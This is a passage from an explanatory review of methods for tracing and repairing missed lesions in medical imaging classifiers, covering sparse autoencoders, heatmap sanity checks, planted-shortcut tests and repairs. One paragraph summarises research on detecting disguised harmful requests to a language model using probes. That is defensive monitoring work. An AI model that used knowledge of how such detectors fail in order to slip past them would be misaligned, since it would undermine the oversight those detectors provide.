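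The signal for a finding can be just as concentrated in raw channels as in latents. In *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders* (2026), the ten most informative of 1,152 channels for each of 18 findings on chest CT gave an average AUROC of 0.798, compared with 0.793 for all the channels. The models and tasks differ, so the results for channels and latents aren't directly comparable, but a signal that fits in ten latents isn't by itself a reason to use latents instead of neurons.

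Nakka also checked whether the latents respond to the lesions. In the example heatmaps for calcification, seven of the top ten latents were strongly active inside the marked region. But on a localization scale where 1 is perfect, the best calcification latent scored only 0.278 and the best mass latent 0.316, while three of the top ten for each finding scored below 0.01. These figures come from versions of Mammo-CLIP fine-tuned for each finding. Without fine-tuning, none of the top latents scored above 0.085.

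Latent 15699 responded to the image background and stayed active whether or not the mammogram showed calcification. Nakka takes this as evidence that the model relies partly on irrelevant features. However, a latent with the same activation on every scan works like a bias, which can cause misses without affecting AUROC. Nakka did not report switching off this latent alone and did not analyse misses separately, so it is unknown whether the latent contributes to them.

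In *MEDSAE*, Renzulli and colleagues trained 8,192 latents on the 512 outputs of MedCLIP, a model of chest X-rays and reports. About 30% of the latents were inactive. The rest were slightly more specific to single findings than the original outputs, with an average entropy of 2.25 against 2.38 (0 means that a unit correlates with only one finding). The names MedGemma gave passed the matching test with at least 70% accuracy for 21 latents but only two of the original outputs. Having 16 times as many latents as outputs exaggerates this difference, but the latents' accuracies also tended to be higher.

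A latent can mix a disease with a shortcut, just as a neuron can. For example, one of the 21 names combines a severe right-sided pneumothorax with air under the skin and multiple lines or tubes. If the latent with that name doesn't activate on a missed pneumothorax, an investigator can't tell whether the network failed to respond to the disease or the patient had no lines or tubes.

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) used 909,873 CT and MRI images in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*. For one of the two models they studied, ten latents recovered 87.8% of the full model's AUROC on tasks such as recognising anatomy. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, which is about 55% of the full model's 0.907. The dataset excludes pathological cases, so these results don't show whether latents capture disease.

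### Quiet latents in failed tumour outlines

Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, examined what happens to latents when a network fails on a cancer scan. Their network, a version of the vision transformer MedSAM, does segmentation rather than classification, outlining tumours on prostate MRI, pancreatic CT and brain MRI. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each of layers 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Each autoencoder had 1,536 latents, of which about eight could be active at once in any patch of the image.

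A segmentation counted as a failure if its Dice score was at or below a set limit. Dice is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the sum of their areas, so it is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. In the main prostate dataset, failures had fewer and weaker active latents than successes. The averages differed by more than 1.8 standard deviations on both measures. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a random success would have more active latents than a random failure about 90% of the time. In a second prostate dataset, which was not used to train the model, the difference was about 1.2 standard deviations.

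Some latents corresponded to anatomy. Ma and colleagues named a latent after an annotated structure if its active area overlapped that structure with an IoU of at least 0.5, and two radiologists agreed with all the names they were shown. The latents for two prostate zones were active in both a successful case and a failure, but latent 469, named "tumor", was strongly active in the success and almost inactive in the failure.

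Ma and colleagues then trained a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict failure from the latents at all six layers. The table shows how well it worked with different layers. F1, out of 100, combines the share of failures the classifier caught with the share of its warnings that were right. The Dice scores, also out of 100, are averages after the program corrected the outlines.

| Layers supplying the latents | F1 for detecting failures | Dice after correction |
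|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 44.5 | 47.5 |
| 5 and 7 | 50.4 | 48.8 |
| 9 and 11 | 57.6 | 49.6 |
| All six | 63.5 | 50.1 |

Later layers predicted failure better, and combining all the layers worked best. Ma and colleagues suggest that a missed tumour might reflect an error in early layers, while mistaking benign tissue for cancer might reflect an error in deep layers. The comparison doesn't test this idea, because it pools every kind of failure. It also shows where failure is easiest to predict, which may be well after the layer where the evidence was lost.

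The latents predicted failure better than the model's confidence did. On the unseen prostate dataset, the latent-based detector had an AUROC of 0.736, while four detectors based on confidence scored between 0.480 and 0.531, close to chance. On the main prostate dataset, the latent-based detector also beat a method that compares the model's outlines across six flipped or slightly altered versions of each image, with an F1 of 63.5 against 59.2.

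Correcting the outlines was less successful. When Ma and colleagues used confidence to find and correct failures, raising F1 by 20 points lowered Dice by 8 to 10 points. The latent-based correction lowered average Dice much less, from 51.3 to 50.1.

The study is hard to use for explaining false negatives, mainly because it counts any outline with too little overlap as a "failure". The published examples are tumours predicted where none exist and outlines that are much too large or too small, and the supplement labels failures as false positives. The brain dataset contains only patients with tumours, but even there the study doesn't report complete misses separately. The correction only decides which predicted patches to keep, so it also can't recover a tumour when the model predicted none.

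The tumour latent's inactivity might cause a miss, or it might only reflect evidence lost in an earlier layer. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method records which latents occur, not how they cause an outcome. In their one causal test, amplifying latent 469 in layer 11 added false positives and lowered Dice by 0.173, whereas amplifying a random latent raised Dice by 0.035 and reconstruction alone raised it by 0.013. So the latent influences the outline. The missing experiment is to activate it at the site of a missed tumour and see whether the outline appears. The investigator would have to set the latent to its value in a similar tumour that the model found, because doubling a value of zero leaves it at zero.

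### What reconstruction leaves out

A latent can also be silent because of the autoencoder rather than the classifier. Suppose a feature has strength a in the layer's activations, and its direction doesn't overlap with any others. The loss for its latent is

(a − u)² + λu

which is smallest at u = a − λ/2, or at u = 0 if a is less than λ/2. With λ at 0.4, a feature of strength 1 gives a latent of 0.8, but a feature of strength 0.15 gives a latent of zero. A faint lesion could therefore be present in the layer and absent from the latents. Versions that keep a fixed number of latents have a similar problem, since a lesion can drop out because other features in the same patch are stronger.

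An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well overall and still lose the signal from a small lesion, which may account for very little of the variance. *PSF-Med* (2026), which studies medical models whose answers change when a question is reworded, uses an autoencoder that leaves only 0.54% of the variance in activations unexplained, but a small lesion's signal could fall within that 0.54%. Wesp and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a network with random weights. Some explained up to 91.5% of the variance in its activations, but AUROC on the anatomical tasks never exceeded 0.651.

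For a particular miss, an investigator can check the part of the activation that the autoencoder did not reconstruct, h − ĥ. If a linear probe finds the lesion there but not in the reconstruction, the investigator can infer little about the classifier from the lesion latent being inactive.

### Latents that change between training runs

Retraining an autoencoder on the same data often produces different latents, which suggests that latents aren't the network's real units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on the same layer of a language model, changing only the random starting weights. Just 30% of the latents were shared between runs. Autoencoders that keep only the k largest latents varied more than those with an activity penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that latents are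 a useful way to divide up a layer's activations, rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model, and found that, on average, a latent had a match with a similar direction in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 30%, but the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules differ.

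Most latents in the GPT-2 study reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the language model's predictions far more than removing the unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for how rarely those activate. The unstable latents also fell within much the same group of directions in each run, as if two runs on the invented two-neuron layer had described the same plane with different pairs of axes. Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled latents from several runs and built a more stable dictionary from the ones that recurred, with no apparent loss in reconstruction.

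This reply is less reassuring for rare lesions. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of the text positions, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so latents for uncommon patterns may be the least reproducible. These figures may not carry over from text to scans, but an investigator who attributes a miss to a latent should retrain the autoencoder several times and check whether the same explanation recurs.

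### Comparisons with simpler methods

The most prominent criticism came from Google DeepMind in 2025, when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders helped detect harmful requests to a language model, including requests disguised in ways not seen in training. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations was nearly perfect, even on the new disguises. A detector that used a single autoencoder latent couldn't fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 latents fitted them and worked on similar requests, but did distinctly worse on the new disguises.

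Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the reconstructed activations also did significantly worse on the new disguises than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. The team gave this line of research a lower priority.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on latents with ordinary logistic regression on 113 datasets and found that the probes on latents did worse on average. Their post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes early gains that disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

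These results come from language models, but they suggest that a linear probe is the better first choice for checking whether a layer contains evidence of a known disease, provided labelled scans are available. The case for sparse autoencoders is stronger when nobody knows what to look for. Smith and colleagues still consider them promising for exploring failures nobody can explain, and quickly found misleading patterns in the training data with their own autoencoder. This advantage is disputed, however, because Kantamneni and colleagues found similar patterns with simpler methods.

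### Finding shortcuts without naming them first

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tried this kind of exploration on a pneumothorax classifier. In their training data, every patient with a pneumothorax had a chest drain and no other patient did. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 latents on the network that supplies the classifier's inputs, and kept the 120 latents that best separated the two groups. A language model then described what each latent highlighted and scored how likely it was to be a misleading cue rather than evidence of pneumothorax.

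The language model picked out 38 latents. Some responded to chest drains, and others to heart-monitor leads, text on the image and the image border. Fel and colleagues used these latents to identify directions in the activations, then trained the classifier with a penalty for relying on those directions. They grouped the test patients by whether they had a pneumothorax and whether they had a drain. Accuracy in the worst of the four groups was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with balanced training data. Several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded the accuracy from balanced data.

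This is encouraging because the method found the drain without anyone naming it. However, the researchers still used drain labels to balance the 600 X-rays from which they calculated the directions, and to choose the settings. A direction calculated straight from the drain labels also closed most of the gap, so the autoencoder is mainly useful when a shortcut is unknown. Each test group had only 25 patients, and the worst-group figure doesn't distinguish pneumothoraces missed in patients without a drain from false alarms in patients with one.

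None of these medical studies activated a silent latent in a missed case. Doing so would also allow a direct comparison with neurons. An investigator could take a missed lesion and a detected copy of it, and restore in turn the ten latents with the largest effects, the ten most influential channels, and the direction found by a linear probe. The changes would have to be equal in size, because one latent can alter every channel in the layer. If the selected latents closed more of the logit gap than the channels did, and random latents closed almost none, the selected latents would explain that miss better. If the channels did equally well, the latents' only advantage would be clearer names.

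## How can one tell whether a claimed cause is right?

A heatmap always has a brightest region, and a ranking of channels always has a top channel, even if neither has anything to do with the miss. Looking plausible is also weak evidence that an explanation is right, since false alarms in the three-site heatmap study usually had maps as plausible as those of correct detections. An investigator has to test the method, and then the cause it gives for a particular miss.

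### Scrambling the network

One simple check is to damage the classifier and see whether the explanation changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two versions in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, working from the output back to the input, and compared the heatmaps at each stage with the originals. In the second, they trained a copy of the network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a normally trained network. If a method's maps barely change, they can't explain what the classifier learned.

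Maps from gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomized, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training.

Integrated gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, partly because the formula multiplies by the pixel values. But when the researchers took the signs of the values into account, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. A map that shows only the size of each value could therefore hide the difference between a trained network and one with random weights.

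Passing the check is only weak evidence that a method identifies the right cause. A program that used the network's weights to generate random noise would pass, because changing the weights would change the noise. Grad-CAM passed even though it located pneumothoraces poorly in Arun and colleagues' tests.

Failing a sanity check is not always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result depends on the images and the task. In its experiment, each image contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps differed from those of a random network, so it passed.

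### Removing what the heatmap marks

A deletion test checks whether the marked regions affect the output:

1. Divide the scan into patches and rank them by their heatmap values.
2. Remove the highest-ranked patches, run the classifier and record its confidence.
3. Remove more patches in order until none are left.
4. Plot confidence against the share of the scan removed, and measure the area under the curve.

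In a deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked patches first, a small area under the confidence curve means that confidence fell quickly, as it should if the heatmap ranked the patches well. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the highest-ranked patches first, so a large area is better.

The usual deletion test suits detections better than misses, because in a miss the confidence in the disease is already low. For a miss, a better version removes the regions that most lowered the disease logit and checks whether the logit rises faster than it does when patches are removed in random order. The test can be circular, because an occlusion map tends to do well if the test covers patches in the same way that the map did.

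How a patch is removed can decide the result, as *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* showed with breast MRI. The researchers trained a transformer to label scans as malignant, benign or lesion-free, and used seven methods to make heatmaps for 116 test scans. For the five methods that produce a separate map for each class, they compared four ways of removing a patch: painting it black, painting it white, painting it the darkest value in the image, and blocking the transformer's attention to it. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

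| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value | Blocked attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

The table omits the fifth method, GMAR, because the paper gives it two different scores for the same blocked-attention test, 0.412 and 0.445.

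With black patches, no method clearly beat random removal, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. The black and white values lay outside the range of any test scan, so the network may have responded to the strange patches themselves. When the researchers blocked attention instead, HiResCAM beat random removal by 0.095. The same two methods led under all four kinds of removal, with overlapping confidence intervals, although the researchers conclude that rankings depend strongly on the test. The kind of removal mostly affected whether the other methods appeared to work at all.

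The classifier gave almost half of the malignant scans another label. The study doesn't report heatmap performance separately for those scans, so its results don't show which method works best on false negatives.

### Three tests of medical vision-language models

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, used several tests to audit vision-language models that answer questions about chest X-rays. They checked whether a heatmap covered the box a radiologist had drawn better than it covered boxes placed elsewhere, and whether it fell inside radiologists' outlines on a second set of X-rays. They also masked patches of the X-ray one at a time (256 patches for most models) and checked whether the heatmap was strongest where masking a patch most weakened the model's answer.

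MedGemma's attention covered the true boxes less well (0.037) than boxes the researchers had shifted or placed at random (0.042 to 0.052). The correlation between attention and the effect of hiding a patch was close to zero in every case. It was −0.098 for the original MedGemma and −0.117 for Qwen3-VL, so attention was slightly weaker where the patches mattered more. On another dataset, MedGemma's correlation was +0.061.

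LLaVA-RAD had a correlation of +0.137, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. Tracing one of its misses to a region of the X-ray would therefore almost certainly be wrong. With a vision-language model, it makes sense to remove the whole image first and see whether the answer changes.

Sadanandan and Behzadan report that every vision-language model failed at least one test and that two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed all three, but the published evidence for the classifiers is limited. It includes comparisons with radiologists' outlines for both classifiers and an insertion test for one, but no patch-by-patch comparison for either. The peak of that one classifier's Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline in 37.5% of cases, compared with 39.7% for one heatmap method on a fine-tuned MedGemma. In the insertion test, its map beat a random order by 0.024, and the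 largest difference for a vision-language model was also 0.024. The audit doesn't analyse false negatives separately.

### Planting a cause

These tests don't compare an explanation with a known right answer, and neither did the attention-head ablations. The strongest test available is to plant a known cause of false negatives in a model and check whether the method finds it.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted a shortcut in photographs of birds and dogs by placing every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the shortcut. Heatmaps from all the methods tested gave weight to the background.

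Wrong training labels were harder to find. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels and compared each mislabelled image's heatmap with the one from a network trained on the correct label. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the pairs scored between 0.73 and 0.99. If a classifier misses faint lesions because annotators labelled similar ones "normal", its heatmaps may not reveal that cause.

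The researchers also asked 54 people whether classifiers of dog breeds were fit for sale. When heatmaps revealed the background shortcut, the median rating was 2 or 3 out of 5, depending on the method, and some participants still recommended the model. Participants firmly rejected classifiers with other defects, but mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong.

In a later study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained some networks to judge bone age from hand X-rays and others on knee X-rays. They planted a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. For example, every hand X-ray from a child before puberty had the tag "MGH". To confirm that a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that the network had assigned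 to other classes. They called the network defective if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class, and normal if, for every cue, fewer than 10% did.

The table shows how closely the heatmaps of tagged X-rays matched a map that marks only the tag. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image.

| Heatmap method | Hand, network relies on tag | Hand, network ignores tag | Knee, network relies on tag | Knee, network ignores tag |
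|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The heatmaps marked the tag almost as strongly when the network did not use it as when the network relied on it. For SmoothGrad on knee images, the difference was only 0.01. A bright tag on a heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the tag caused a miss. Every heatmap method performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for. Concept vectors raised fewer false alarms and detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, but they also failed on the blur.

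A later paper outside medicine, *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), reports a similar result. Researchers added coughs to the training data of a network that recognises emotions in speech, and the explanations located the coughs with an average AUROC of 0.92. But in the published example, a network trained on the original recordings also gave the cough some importance.

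### Why it helps to suspect the cause already

An investigator who suspects that a tag influences the classifier can choose scans that have one, compute the heatmap for the class that the tag favours, and check whether it highlights the tag. A better test is to erase the tag and run the classifier again. Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may examine only scans without one, which can't reveal its effect.

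Adebayo and colleagues imitated this second situation in their 2022 study by comparing heatmaps of untagged hands from defective and normal networks. The similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation, so its maps showed little sign of the defect. It was only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods, but a hospital would have trouble using that difference because it would rarely have a normal copy for comparison. Arun and colleagues also found that even normal copies of one network can produce quite different heatmaps.

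The 2022 study also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, no group conclusively rejected the defective model, whichever explanation they saw. When participants were warned, only the group using concept vectors rejected it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

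More recent methods try to automate the search for shortcuts. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) searches a vision transformer for features that strongly affect a class but rarely occur with it. It found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, both of which earlier researchers had identified. *SPELUNKA* (2026) searches vision-language models for unexpected associations using written captions, without labelled groups or manual inspection. Rediscovering known shortcuts is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many unknown ones a method misses.

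In the pneumothorax experiment, Fel and colleagues gave their language model two prompts. One asked whether a latent marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. The other asked only whether it marked a cue that was not itself evidence of pneumothorax. The second is closer to a blind search, but chest drains are such a well-known shortcut that the language model's training text probably mentioned them, so a fair blind test needs a less well-known defect.

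Some shortcuts are also invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites earlier work by the same researchers, which found that classifiers of Alzheimer's disease on MRI use signs of a patient's sex and race that nobody can see on the scan. The researchers compared heatmaps for the disease with heatmaps for those attributes, so they too had to decide in advance which attributes to test.

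### What counts as the right answer

Planted tests need a definition of the right answer, and one common definition doesn't suit misses. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give an example with two measurements:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Suppose a model receives two measurements, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal of interest and d is a disturbance. The model can recover the signal exactly by computing x₁ − x₂, so it gives x₂ a weight of −1 even though x₂ contains no information about the signal. Such an input is called a suppressor variable. Gjølbye and colleagues treat any credit that an explanation gives to a suppressor variable as a false positive, and their method, PatternLocal, is designed to remove that credit. They test it on artificial images and on brain MRI with artificial lesions, where they know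 which pixels contain the signal.

Now suppose that s is the brightness of a lesion, d is the exposure of the whole X-ray, and the classifier measures x₁ at the lesion and x₂ in the background. With s = 1 and d = 0.5, the score is x₁ − x₂ = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, which is above a threshold of 0.5. If an artefact raises only x₂, to 1.3, the score falls to 0.2 and the classifier misses the lesion. The background caused this miss, but a benchmark that accepts only the lesion's pixels would mark that answer wrong. The right answer for a false negative should be whatever the investigator can change to restore the detection.

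### A planted-cause test for misses

The following test would check whether a method can explain false negatives. It uses three kinds of classifier, trained in the same way except for the planted defect:

- **Small lesions absent:** The diseased training scans include only large lesions. Extra scans with large lesions replace the ones removed, so that the number of diseased scans stays the same.
- **Suppressing marker:** Half of the healthy training scans have a small marker in one corner, and no diseased scan does. The marker then lowers the disease score, like the coloured patches in Hesse and colleagues' skin-lesion experiment.
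- **No defect:** The training scans are unaltered.

A second marker, equally common on healthy and diseased scans, is a decoy in all three. The test scans include both markers and lesions of every size.

The organisers first have to confirm that each defect changed the classifier as intended. They can add the suppressing marker to diseased scans that the classifier detects and count how many become misses. Adebayo and colleagues' limits of 85% for a defective network and 10% for a normal one would work for this test. For the missing lesions, they can compare the classifier with one that has no defect, at the same specificity. Sensitivity should be lower for small lesions but not for large ones.

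The analysts then receive coded classifiers, some misses and detections, and the output of a single method. They don't know which defects are possible. For each classifier, they write down the defect they suspect, the misses it explains and a change that should correct them. After that, they see the three descriptions and choose one. The difference between their two answers measures how much knowing what to look for helps. A comparison group receives the scans and the classifiers' outputs but no explanations, because careful readers might notice on their own that most of the misses have a marker.

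The organisers should decide what counts as success before the test begins. If each of 12 classifiers is randomly assigned one of the three conditions, an analyst who guesses has about a 2% chance of getting 8 or more right. A method succeeds if its analysts get at least 8 right, do better than the comparison group, and rarely report a defect in a sound classifier.

The method also has to explain individual misses. The classifier would miss some marked scans even without the marker, so the organisers erase the marker from each scan and run the classifier again. A good method should separate the misses that this corrects from those that it doesn't. For small lesions, the organisers can enlarge the missed lesion and check whether several sound classifiers detect it at its original size.

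The two defects test a method in different ways. A heatmap with negative values could reveal the marker, but ordinary Grad-CAM for the disease discards those values. The missing lesions leave nothing on the scan to highlight, so an analyst would have to compare lesions of different sizes. An answer such as "the response at the lesion was weak" shouldn't count as success, because sound classifiers also respond weakly to some lesions. The organisers should repeat the test with weaker defects, such as a marker that also appears on some diseased scans, because real shortcuts are rarely perfect.

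### When several explanations fit

A claimed cause may not be the only explanation that passes every test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

The researchers first found 85 sub-networks that gave the right answer every time with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to assign each neuron a logical role, such as "both inputs are true", that matched its activations. On average, 536 sets of roles fitted each sub-network, which made 45,543 explanations in all.

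Next they took two candidate procedures and searched for neurons that could be carrying out the steps of each. For instance, one can compute "exclusive or" as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They tested each match by changing the neurons and checking whether the output changed as the procedure predicted. Both procedures passed perfectly, in 159 different placements in total.

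In further experiments, enlarging the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but more than one explanation remained. These are toy networks, and nobody can list every explanation of a medical classifier. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

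Suppose a miss could be explained either by a channel that responded weakly to the pleural line or by a later neuron that outweighed it. To decide between these explanations, the investigator needs a change for which they predict different results, such as strengthening the line while holding the later neuron fixed. If no feasible test separates them, either may be good enough to guide a repair. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic position, in which an explanation has to be useful for predicting and controlling behaviour but need not be unique. They also suggest stricter criteria, such as showing that the components left out of an explanation have little effect.

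### False leads among many units

Searching a large network for causes also turns up false ones. Suppose a layer has 2,048 channels, none related to the misses. An investigator compares each channel's activation on missed and detected scans and keeps the channels with a p-value below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. On average, about 102 unrelated channels will pass (2,048 × 0.05). If channels tend to activate together, the average stays the same, but unrelated channels tend to pass in groups, which can look like a real finding.

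The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Each channel then needs a p-value below 0.000024, which keeps the chance of any false lead to at most 5%. Holm's version, which is slightly less strict, takes the p-values from smallest to largest and divides 0.05 by the number of tests remaining. Sadanandan and Behzadan used it across ten chest findings. Their strongest vision-language model had significant results for all of them except pneumothorax, which had eight cases, and lung lesions, which had one.

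There may be too few misses for a channel to pass the corrected test, even if it separates them completely from detections. For example, a channel might be less active on every missed scan than on any detected one. With five misses and five detections, there are 252 ways to divide the ten scans into two groups of five, and two of them separate the activations completely. The p-value is therefore 2/252, or about 0.008, and the channel fails the corrected test. With ten of each, the p-value is about 0.00001 and the channel passes.

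Naming units requires a similar correction. Yan and colleagues divide the accepted risk of error by the number of names considered. With 1,000 names instead of one, their AUROC formula requires nearly three times as many images for the same accuracy. These extra images are easier to find than extra confirmed misses, which may be scarce, because naming can use ordinary images, which are usually plentiful.

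An investigator can make better use of a small collection by splitting the patients into two groups before the search, then looking for promising channels in one group and testing only those channels on the other. The second test needs its own correction, because if all 102 false leads were tested again at 0.05, about five would pass. If the investigator tests only the best five channels, the corrected significance level is 0.01, which a channel that perfectly separates misses from detections can reach with just five held-out misses and five held-out detections.

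A channel that passes is still only associated with the misses. To test whether it causes them, the investigator should restore its activation to the usual level on the held-out misses and count how many the classifier now detects. The investigator should also change random channels by the same amount for comparison, because almost any large enough change may move a borderline scan over the threshold.

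## Does acting on a trace reduce misses?

Once a trace has passed its tests, the next step is to repair the cause of the misses. The repair is useful only if it works better than lowering the classifier's threshold, which also reduces misses and requires no tracing.

### The baseline that a repair has to beat

In a hypothetical programme that screens 10,000 people, 60 have cancer. The classifier has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, so it misses 9 cancers and raises 994 false alarms. If a lower threshold finds 3 more cancers but reduces specificity to 87%, it adds about 298 false alarms, or roughly 100 for each extra cancer. A repair is worth having if it finds those 3 cancers while adding fewer false alarms than the lower threshold does.

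Lowering the threshold for a positive result to reduce misses can flag many more examinations. Imaging Technology News (2025) reports a test of mammography software that rates each examination's risk. Counting only "elevated" ratings as positive gave a sensitivity of 74.4% and flagged 14.0% of examinations. Counting "intermediate" ratings too raised sensitivity to 94.0% but flagged 41.8% of examinations.

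Some repairs have the same effect as lowering the threshold. If fine-tuning adds 0.3 to every logit, for example, misses fall as much as they would if the threshold were 0.3 lower. To rule this out, researchers can hold the rate of one kind of error fixed and compare the other. Results for *AUCReshaping*, a fine-tuning method, allow this comparison for pneumothorax. At a threshold that missed 5% of pneumothoraces, the better of two settings raised the share of other X-rays correctly cleared from 75.4% to 78.7%. At a threshold that missed 2%, the share rose from 65.2% to 76.9%. In a network with different pretraining, the share rose from 64.3% to 72.5% at the first threshold but fell from 66.6% to 63.1% at the second.

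### What an unrepaired miss can cost

A classifier's miss does more harm if it also leads the radiologist to overlook the cancer. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service to read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later, they reread the mammograms with Lunit's software, which marks suspicious regions. In the 14 cases where the software missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided (ten cancers) to 39% with the software (five or six).

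The full study appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026. The readers' eyes also settled on fewer points per second when the software had missed a cancer (0.44, against 0.47 unaided). If the same sensitivities applied to the 9 misses in the imaginary programme, readers would find about 3 fewer of those cancers with the software than without it.

That estimate is only an illustration, because the researchers deliberately included many software errors. Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that they also tested only one company's product and that the readers had little experience of using AI. Every reader worked unaided first, so the order of the two sessions could have affected the results. But readers behaved similarly in another study, in Milan, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. They followed deliberately wrong AI advice in about a third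 of cases.

False marks did less harm. On healthy mammograms that the software had wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers want companies to concentrate on reducing misses, because readers can dismiss false marks. They also want companies to do this without adding marks, since the median reading time was 34 seconds with four or more marks and 25 seconds with none. This is another reason to look for repairs that add fewer marks than lowering the threshold does.

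### Matching the repair to the cause

| What the trace found | Repair to try first |
|---|---|
| Scores run low throughout a hospital or patient group | A new threshold, or recalibrated scores |
| Resizing erased the lesion | Larger input images, with retraining |
| The training data had few lesions of this kind | More cases of that kind |
| The last layer contains the evidence but the output makes little use of it | Retraining the last layer |
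| A component carries a shortcut | Penalising, suppressing or editing that component |

Larger images help only if shrinking them had removed useful detail, which is why the highest magnification in the lymph-node study did not further improve detection of micrometastases. A developer can therefore predict which misses larger images should correct, then check whether those are the ones that disappear.

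A hospital may not have enough cases of a rare kind of lesion to improve a classifier by adding them to its training data. *RoentMod* makes more cases by editing real X-rays. Adding the edited scans to ChestX-ray14 raised AUROC by 3% to 19% on test images from that collection and from the collection used to train the image generator. On some other hospitals' images, models trained on far more real scans did better than those trained with the edited scans. The published comparison gives AUROC but not the number of misses.

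Adding training data can also leave a shortcut in place. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that more scans do not necessarily help, but that more accurately labelled and less biased scans can. If a classifier misses pneumothoraces without chest drains, adding more scans with drains will probably strengthen the shortcut.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks often learn the right features even when they rely on a shortcut. They trained a network on photographs in which every waterbird was in front of water and every landbird in front of land. It classified only 38.4% of the worst-performing group correctly when the backgrounds varied. On a plain grey background, accuracy for the harder bird type was 94%, so the network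 had learned to recognise the birds. Their repair has four steps:

1. Train the network as usual.
2. Set aside images that were not used for training, with equal numbers from each combination of label and shortcut.
3. Run the images through the network and store the activations that enter its last layer.
4. Fit a new last layer to those activations, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

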